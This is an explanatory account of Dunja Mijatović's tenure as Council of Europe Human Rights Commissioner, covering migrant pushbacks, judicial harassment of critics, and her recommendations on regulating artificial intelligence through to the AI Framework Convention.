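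In March 2021, Mijatović reviewed the results in the Council of Europe's *A distress call for human rights* (2021), which her office prepared with the migration researcher Matteo Villa. The report covers July 2019 to December 2020 and found little improvement. No state seemed to have sent additional search and rescue ships to the central Mediterranean, where most of the deaths occurred. The EU's naval operation Sophia had rescued more than 35,000 people between January 2016 and July 2018, but none of its ships had carried out a rescue in the central Mediterranean since August 2018. Its successor, Irini, patrolled further east, where it was less likely to meet boats in distress, and the EU would renew the operation only if it did not attract migrants.

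States had moved from ships to aircraft, drones and satellites, and shared the information these gathered with the Libyan authorities, among others, so that the Libyan Coast Guard could intercept the boats. The report cites International Organization for Migration figures of 9,225 people landed in Libya after interception or return in 2019 and 11,891 in 2020, a rise of about 29%. It counts more than 2,600 deaths in the Mediterranean over the eighteen months. The Council of Europe's press release, *European countries must urgently change their migration policies*, gives more than 2,400 for the same period, and both documents state that the true number may be higher. Deaths had fallen in absolute terms because fewer people were attempting the crossing, but the risk to each person had been slowly rising since the first wave of the pandemic.

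The governments' responses varied. Malta maintained that it was not solely responsible for taking in people rescued in its search area. Italy passed a decree in August 2019 that restricted the landing of rescued people, then softened it in October 2020 for ships that had informed the rescue authorities immediately and followed their instructions. Some states reconsidered their support for the Libyan Coast Guard, but the report, which covers the effect of the Commissioner's own advice, attributes this mainly to lawsuits by NGOs and others.

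The Assembly took up the recommendation in a later PACE report, which included a draft resolution calling on states to respect it when sharing responsibility for migrants. But the Assembly's resolutions do not bind governments either, and the text was addressed to all 47 members, so each could assume it applied mainly to the others.

### Pushbacks from Greece

Mijatović visited Greece in June 2018 and October 2019. Her report on the first visit urged the authorities to end "pushbacks", in which officers return people across a border without examining their cases. On 3 May 2021, she wrote to the Greek ministers for citizens' protection, migration and shipping that allegations of pushbacks had persisted at both the land and sea borders with Turkey (Council of Europe, 2021).

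She based the letter on other institutions' findings. The Council's anti-torture committee had received "consistent and credible allegations" of pushbacks at the Evros river. Five days before the letter, Greece's Ombudsman had published an interim report in which the alleged pushbacks appeared to follow a standard practice: people in uniforms without identification arrested migrants, held them briefly in unidentified buildings, took their belongings and put them on boats to the Turkish bank. The UN refugee agency had information on more than a hundred incidents at sea in 2020 and more than twenty in the first quarter of 2021. Mijatović was particularly concerned by reports that Greek officers had put people who had already reached the islands on life rafts and pushed them back into Turkish waters.

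Her legal argument applied whether or not the migrants had a right to stay. Article 3 of the Convention prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, and a state may not send anyone to a place where they face such treatment. If officers return people without identifying them or hearing their reasons, the state cannot know whether it is breaking that rule. She asked the ministers to end the practice, to have every allegation investigated independently and effectively, and to act on the Ombudsman's proposals. She also asked them to ease the registration rules for NGOs and to reconsider plans for closed reception centres on the islands.

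The Greek government (2021) replied eight days later and conceded almost nothing. The three ministers called the allegations "largely unsubstantiated" and said they did not match the coast guard's established procedures. They said Greece had faced an organised attempt by thousands of people to enter illegally in early 2020, with Turkish help, and had a duty to protect the EU's external border. According to the ministers, the authorities had coordinated more than 800 incidents at sea that year with no deaths during rescues. They accused smugglers and their supporters of spreading misleading information to damage the officers' reputation, and said the authorities did investigate and punish misconduct. They defended the NGO register as ensuring transparency and quality. They also said residents of the new centres would be free to come and go, except those in the section for people awaiting removal.

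The ministers' reply has some merit. Greece was dealing with a real crisis at its border, and the ministers said that the migrant population on five islands had fallen by more than 70%. But Greece could have rescued many people at sea and still turned other boats back, and officers on the river at night may not have followed the written procedures. The reply also doesn't mention the Ombudsman's findings, which would have been hard to blame on smugglers.

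After a migrant boat sank off Pylos in June 2023, killing more than 80 people and leaving many hundreds missing, Mijatović wrote to Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis that Greece was legally obliged to investigate effectively. The Council of Europe's *Pylos shipwreck investigation* reports her concern about pressure on survivors and irregularities in the collection of evidence, which might have drawn attention away from the coast guard's role.

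On 7 January 2025, nine months after Mijatović left office, the Court found that Greece had illegally deported a Turkish woman, identified as A.R.E., and described the practice of pushbacks as systematic (Los Angeles Times, *European court rules against Greece over migrant’s illegal deportation, calls practice ‘systematic’*, 2025). The judgment supports the main claim in Mijatović's letter and makes the ministers' answer look much weaker. It does not show that her letter influenced the judges, who had held their own hearing, almost entirely on evidence. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, the Court kept a high standard of proof for individual cases even after recognising the general practice. That standard may be very hard to meet for someone whose phone and papers officers have taken.

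### Croatia and the use of the Court

Mijatović took her concerns about Croatia to judges. In 2018 she had raised collective expulsions and police violence at the border with Bosnia and Herzegovina. Two years later she found that the violence was increasing despite the government's promises and that officers were still acting with impunity. Agence Europe's *Dunja Mijatović criticises impunity of Croatian law enforcement agencies* reports that she had called for prompt, effective and independent investigations.

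In June 2020 she told the Court that she would intervene in the cases of three Syrians, and on 22 December she submitted her observations. According to the Council of Europe, they concerned summary returns from Croatia to Bosnia. An intervention has an advantage over a letter because the government has to answer the applicants' complaint before judges, who also read the Commissioner's account. But it is slow, and the Court decides only the cases that applicants manage to bring.

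Croatian authorities repeatedly denied the reports of pushbacks. Courthouse News quoted Amnesty International as saying that a Court ruling against Croatia in a separate asylum case confirmed those reports. It also reported that the interior ministry had criticised news outlets and humanitarian groups that alleged mistreatment. Mijatović drew on facts documented by numerous human rights organisations in her statement on Croatia, whereas in her letter to Greece she could also cite official bodies such as the Ombudsman.

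### Courts used against critics

Mijatović had spent years at the OSCE counting journalists in Turkish prisons. As Commissioner, she could address the courts themselves, and she covered their treatment of lawyers and activists as well as journalists. Ebru Timtik, a Turkish lawyer sentenced to thirteen and a half years over alleged links to a banned militant group, died in August 2020 after a 238-day hunger strike to demand a fair trial. Mijatović said that Turkey's judicial system had become a tool to silence lawyers, human rights defenders and journalists.

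A month later she issued a statement on Yuri Dmitriev, a historian of Soviet repression whom the supreme court of Karelia, in Russia, had sentenced to thirteen years in a high-security prison. In the statement, reproduced on humanrightsdefenders.blog, she noted that a court had earlier acquitted him on the same charges and that his chosen lawyer had been absent from the appeal. She saw the case as part of a wider pattern of judicial harassment and named four other people whose prosecution she said should stop. She also asked Russia to make structural legal and political changes so that civil society could work safely.

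Russia was then still a member of the Council of Europe and had to cooperate with the Commissioner. In 2022 the organisation excluded it over the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Exclusion was the organisation's strongest political sanction, but it also ended Russia's obligation to admit the Commissioner or answer her questions. The case for expelling a state that has invaded its neighbour is strong, though the expulsion cost people like Dmitriev some outside protection.

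In February 2024, one of Mijatović's last reports combined her work on migration and the protection of critics. She described growing intimidation of people who help refugees, especially in Hungary, Greece, Lithuania, Italy, Croatia and Poland. Attackers had beaten them, destroyed their vehicles and targeted them with arson and bombs. States added to the intimidation by prosecuting helpers, restricting access to border zones and carrying out surveillance, which could expose confidential conversations between lawyers and asylum seekers. Mijatović attributed this to a policy that treated migration mainly as a security matter and anyone who assisted migrants as an obstacle. Nearly five years earlier, she had asked states to stop harassing rescue organisations.

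### The last report and afterwards

She presented her final annual report to the Assembly in January 2024. According to Agence Europe's *Dunja Mijatović calls for “regaining lost ground” on human rights* (2024), she said democracy and human rights had come under "enormous stress" since her election and spoke of regaining lost ground. In 2019 she had warned that Europe was on a dangerous path and needed to reverse course. By her own account it had not done so, although no Commissioner could have prevented a pandemic or the invasion of Ukraine. In her farewell statement, she singled out the invasion as a sign of how fragile peace was. She also acknowledged some progress and asked governments to give young people real influence and to keep working on the environment and artificial intelligence.

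That same January the Assembly chose Michael O'Flaherty, an Irish human rights lawyer who had directed the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. Like Mijatović, he won in a second round with just under half the votes. Agence Europe reported 104 votes for O'Flaherty, 70 for Meglena Kuneva of Bulgaria and 37 for Manfred Nowak of Austria. He took office on 1 April 2024, announced that his first visit would be to Ukraine, and promised to help get the Court's judgments carried out.

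In November 2026, Mijatović and Damir Kapidžić, a political scientist at the University of Sarajevo, appeared on a podcast by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, to discuss whether the Dayton system now stands in the way of Bosnian democracy. Slobodna Bosna's *31 GODINU NAKON DEJTONA, STIŽE BRUTALNA DIJAGNOZA* (2026) reports that they talked about discrimination against citizens, the political use of the wartime past and the EU's share of responsibility for Bosnia's stagnation.

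## How artificial intelligence came onto the Commissioner's agenda

Mijatović did not mention artificial intelligence (AI) when she was a candidate for Commissioner, but three months after taking office she announced that she would make it a focus of her mandate.

### January to July 2018

In the written replies that the Eastern Partnership Civil Society Forum published on 8 January 2018, Mijatović, then a candidate for the Council of Europe post, named ten human rights problems facing Europe:

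- violations of the laws of war
- discrimination against minorities and vulnerable groups
- online radicalisation and extremism aimed at young people
- violence against women and gender inequality
- modern slavery
- refugees drowning in the Mediterranean
- threats to media freedom
- threats to the rule of law and the courts
- religious animosity
- social and economic rights, education and employment

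She introduced these as examples, so the list was not complete. Its omission of AI was hardly unusual that winter, and Le Borgn', her closest rival, left AI off his list too. The item nearest to AI, online radicalisation, concerns what extremists publish, whereas her later work on AI dealt largely with decisions that software makes or shapes.

Estonia was rapidly moving its public services online when she visited in June 2018. The visit was mainly about women's rights and old age, but she also discussed AI and human rights with the prime minister, Jüri Ratas. In her report that September, she asked the authorities to consider ethics and human rights when making laws on robots and AI in the care of older people.

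In a Human Rights Comment of 3 July, *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*, Mijatović called the talk with Ratas "promising" and announced that she intended to focus on AI. Her office had probably begun work on the Comment before she travelled to Estonia, since she published it only eighteen days after leaving and it draws on a wide range of studies and legal standards.

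Much of that material came from the Council of Europe itself. Its study *Algorithms and Human Rights* supplied her main example on free speech: Facebook and YouTube filtered violent extremist videos without disclosing how they decided which were illegal. The organisation had modernised its data protection convention that year, and its commission on the efficiency of justice had assembled experts to draft guidelines on algorithms in the courts. A new Commissioner could therefore build on existing work on AI.

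Her years in media regulation may also have drawn her to the subject, though this is an inference. Undisclosed criteria for removing videos resemble the vague speech rules she had opposed at the OSCE, and the joint declaration of March 2017 had already raised the problem of automated removal. But in the Comment she cites the Council's study, not her own experience, and many of her examples come from welfare, employment and policing, which she had never regulated.

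### The argument for strict regulation

Mijatović began with data, arguing that if people feed their biases into a system, knowingly or not, its results will also be biased but will look objective because they were calculated. She cited studies that found Google was more likely to show adverts for highly paid jobs to men than to women. Software used in decisions on healthcare and disability benefits had excluded people who were entitled to them.

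She then said that authorities and companies were acting on these systems' results without transparency, accountability or safeguards in how the systems were designed, worked and might change over time. People harmed by a decision might not know that software had played a part in it, let alone be able to challenge it.

She then described the rights at stake. Companies could combine data on people's health, politics and family life to profile them and predict their behaviour, which threatened privacy. Biased results threatened equality, particularly for women, ethnic minorities, people with disabilities and LGBTI people. Automatic filters could remove lawful speech. Facial recognition could help the police find terrorist suspects, but it also made it easy for governments to watch people permanently, which endangered freedom of assembly and of the press. Mijatović concluded that AI "requires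 strict regulations" to keep it from becoming a modern Frankenstein's monster.

The weak point in Mijatović's argument is that she did not ask whether a flawed algorithm does more harm than the official it replaces, since human officials are biased as well. Her point about secrecy is the better argument for special rules, because a claimant can ask an official for reasons but may find nobody able to explain an algorithm's score. One faulty system can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases.

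Her proposals were also milder than her conclusion. She asked for closer cooperation between states, companies and researchers, more transparency, public education about AI, and better-equipped national human rights institutions. She said states should make companies respect existing standards, including the European Court's case law on private life and surveillance. She did not yet say what the strict regulations should contain.

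### One focus among many

AI took up a small part of her first year. *3rd Quarterly Activity Report 2018* (Mijatović, 2018), which she presented to governments and parliamentarians, lists AI last in its overview of her work from July to September. The report names six news outlets that covered the Comment and more than fifty that covered her July statement on migration. She also published an opinion article on AI on the website openDemocracy.

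Mijatović still kept returning to the subject. In September she raised AI in a video message to a forum of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. In October her office held a training session on business and human rights that touched on AI. In December she told the OSCE's ambassadors that AI was one of her priorities, the last on a list that began with migration. The same month, her office held a round-table in Helsinki on the risks AI posed to human rights defenders and how new technology might help protect them.

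In *Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights calls for human rights…*, published on 26 February, Mijatović (2019) described looking at how AI and robots in social and care services affected older people. Non-governmental organisations had also alerted her to difficulties with automated decisions on social benefits. She argued that states must ensure that private companies designing or using AI do not violate human rights, because states have the legal duty to protect those rights.

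The Council of Europe's *Commissioner Mijatović highlights main human rights challenges in Europe* (2019), which announced her first annual report that April, did not mention AI. The report itself covers AI in the last of its thirteen thematic sections, mostly by summarising the Comment. The Council of Europe's later profile of Mijatović, written for a series on women in its history, also omits AI and highlights her work on hate speech, press freedom and abusive lawsuits against critics.

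### The 2019 Recommendation

On 14 May 2019, five weeks after presenting the annual report, Mijatović published detailed advice to all 47 member states. According to the press release, the Council of Europe's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019), it covers ten areas:

1. human rights impact assessment
2. public consultations
3. human rights standards in the private sector
4. information and transparency
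5. independent oversight
6. non-discrimination and equality
7. data protection and privacy
8. freedom of expression, assembly and association, and the right to work
9. access to remedies
10. public understanding of AI, which she called AI literacy

A human rights impact assessment is a structured check, made before and during use, of how a system could affect people's rights. Under the 2019 Recommendation, a public authority that finds that a system already in use poses a real risk to human rights should suspend the system until safeguards are in place. Authorities should also not use systems too complex for humans to review. The Recommendation always places responsibility for a violation on a person or a legal entity, such as a company or a ministry, and not on the software.

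The rule on complexity is the hardest to apply because much depends on what a court or regulator accepts as review. A strict reading would exclude many machine-learning systems, whose developers can test the results but often cannot trace how the system reached each one. Under a looser reading, an official would only need to be able to check a result against the claimant's file.

If a city wanted to use software to decide who is eligible for a housing benefit, it would first assess which rights the software could affect and whether some groups might lose benefits more often than others. It would do this before buying the software, and would consult the public both during the assessment and when choosing a supplier. Independent experts would then review the system, and the city would publish the findings.

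Once the system was running, the city would have to tell claimants that software had played a part in deciding their claims. A claimant who had been refused could ask for a human to intervene, which helps only if that official has the time and authority to change the result. Claimants who believed the system had violated their rights could seek a remedy from a court or another national authority, and the city or its supplier would have to answer for the error. If a later review found that the software was wrongly rejecting disabled applicants, the city would suspend it while fixing the problem.

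The advice does not bind governments, but the press release stresses that it is based on human rights law that does. Ignoring the Recommendation would not in itself break any law, but a city that did so might still violate the European Convention.

The first reactions came from groups with an interest in particular rules. In *AI systems should respect freedom of assembly and association* (2019), which Civic Space Watch republished, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law welcomed the attention to protest and civil society and called the attached checklist "useful and user-friendly". The trade press focused on facial recognition. Biometric Update's *European Commissioner calls for strict regulation of facial recognition to preserve freedom of assembly* noted that the Recommendation treats biometric data and data on health or political opinions as equally sensitive. The headline wrongly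 called Mijatović a "European Commissioner", the title of the EU's commissioners, who can propose laws.

In *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Lane (2022) assessed whether 99 laws, guidelines and strategies on AI from governments, companies and international bodies made it clearer how human rights law applies. She found that many did, but that further clarification was "badly needed", especially on the responsibilities of private businesses and on rights other than privacy. Without it, victims may not know whom to hold responsible, and companies may not know which standards to follow.

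The 2019 Recommendation partly addresses the concern about rights, since it covers work and assembly as well as privacy. It is less useful to companies because Mijatović addressed it to states. A software supplier would learn its exact duties only when a national parliament wrote them into law.

### What states had done by 2023

In the Council of Europe's *Human rights by design* (May 2023), Mijatović reviewed how governments had responded to her advice on artificial intelligence. She concluded that they had acted on some of it, but not consistently, and that they tended to get involved too late. Nani Jansen Reventlow and Jonathan McCully did research for the review, and Mijatović had exchanged views that March with thirty heads and senior representatives of ombudsman offices, equality bodies and human rights institutions.

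Her best example on impact assessments was the Netherlands. She said that in 2022 it became the first member state to require public institutions to carry out and publish assessments before using algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. However, one of the documents behind this claim is a parliamentary motion, which asks the government to act but does not itself change the law. In most other countries, assessments were voluntary for companies, covered only some rights or relied on vague ethical principles. A 2022 Swedish study found that government agencies knew AI could discriminate but did not systematically look for discrimination when analysing risks.

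Transparency had improved more. In September 2020, Helsinki and Amsterdam opened public registers of the AI systems they used, and other Dutch cities followed. The British government adopted a standard in 2021 for publishing how algorithms support decisions about individuals, and Greece passed a law requiring public bodies to keep a register of automated decision systems. But trade secrets still kept courts and regulators from seeing how some systems worked.

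Member states did worst on public consultation. Several governments had consulted people on national AI strategies, but none appeared to have consulted them on buying or deploying a specific system. The 2019 Recommendation had asked for consultation at least during procurement. This was a serious gap, because people can say more about software that will decide their benefits than about a national strategy.

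Twenty-one of the 46 member states had national plans on business and human rights, but few of these dealt explicitly with AI. Governments relied almost entirely on data protection law and the authorities that enforce it. These authorities can impose fines, but their expertise is in privacy, and an AI system can do harm without processing any personal data. Spain was setting up a separate agency to supervise AI, while France and Finland had created ethics committees.

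In 2020 the District Court of The Hague overturned a law that let the Dutch government use a risk model to identify people suspected of welfare and other fraud, ruling that it violated the right to privacy. The report links this judgment to mistaken repayment demands that ruined families, but it seems to merge two cases. Those demands were part of the separate childcare benefits scandal, over which the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for using a discriminatory algorithm. The authority fined the tax administration another €3.7 million in 2022 for unlawfully processing personal data in a system for identifying fraud.

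These cases show why the order of steps in the 2019 Recommendation matters. An outside review before launch might have found the discrimination before it harmed families, but the fine came afterwards. Litigation was also slow, and secrecy limited what judges could examine. In 2020, a Bologna court found that a food delivery company's algorithm indirectly discriminated against riders, but the company had not disclosed how it calculated their scores.

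Mijatović identified three obstacles. States regulated AI sector by sector and protected only some rights, they shared too little information, and they let companies direct its development instead of encouraging AI that strengthened human rights. She now wanted independent bodies to be able to halt a system, delete its data or have it destroyed. She also wanted the burden of proof in discrimination claims to shift to whoever used the system.

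She also rejected the idea that AI is too technical to regulate. The Council of Europe's *Ensure human rights in the era of AI and unleash its potential* describes this idea as a myth that made senior policymakers reluctant to act. She argued that people can understand traffic rules without being engineers. The comparison works for setting rules, since nobody needs to understand a neural network to decide that claimants should be given reasons for decisions about them. It works less well for enforcement, and in her own report she asks for regulators with technical expertise and access to source code.

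The review shows what states did more clearly than why they did it. The Dutch rules on publication matched her advice, but she did not show that her advice led to them. Governments were responding to scandals, lawsuits and the EU's proposed AI Act at the same time.

### The AI convention

While Mijatović was preparing the review, a Council of Europe committee was negotiating a treaty on AI. Two European networks, one of human rights institutions and one of equality bodies, attended its meetings as observers, and she encouraged their involvement. Peter Svetina, Slovenia's ombudsman, supported a treaty when he joined her in Amsterdam to discuss AI. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman in Amsterdam with the Human Rights Commissioner Dunja Mijatović*, he was concerned that most of the attention went to AI's potential for economic growth.

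As the treaty talks reached their final stage, Mijatović published her demands through the Council of Europe. She said states should have a duty to protect people from violations by companies as well as public authorities, and that any exemption should have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. She also wanted the treaty to set criteria for banning unacceptable uses of AI and to guarantee an effective remedy, including human review of automated decisions.

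The negotiators settled for looser terms on private companies. Each party must address the risks that companies create but can choose how. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

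Her influence on the treaty is hard to establish. She followed the negotiations, argued for certain clauses and had published two sets of recommendations on the subject, but this does not show that negotiators took any clause from her. The outcome on companies suggests that governments preferred to keep their freedom of choice on one of her main demands.

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, five months after she left office. The first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel, as Eunews (2024) reported. Bosnia and Herzegovina signed on 9 December 2025. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). A Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 members among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature.

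The treaty enters into force just over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. The EU was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. By mid-2026 nobody else had ratified.

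In the meantime, the European Convention on Human Rights applies to AI, as Mijatović had argued since 2018. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on AI and HR* confirms that member states must meet their Convention obligations even if they never join the AI treaty, and in areas the treaty does not cover.
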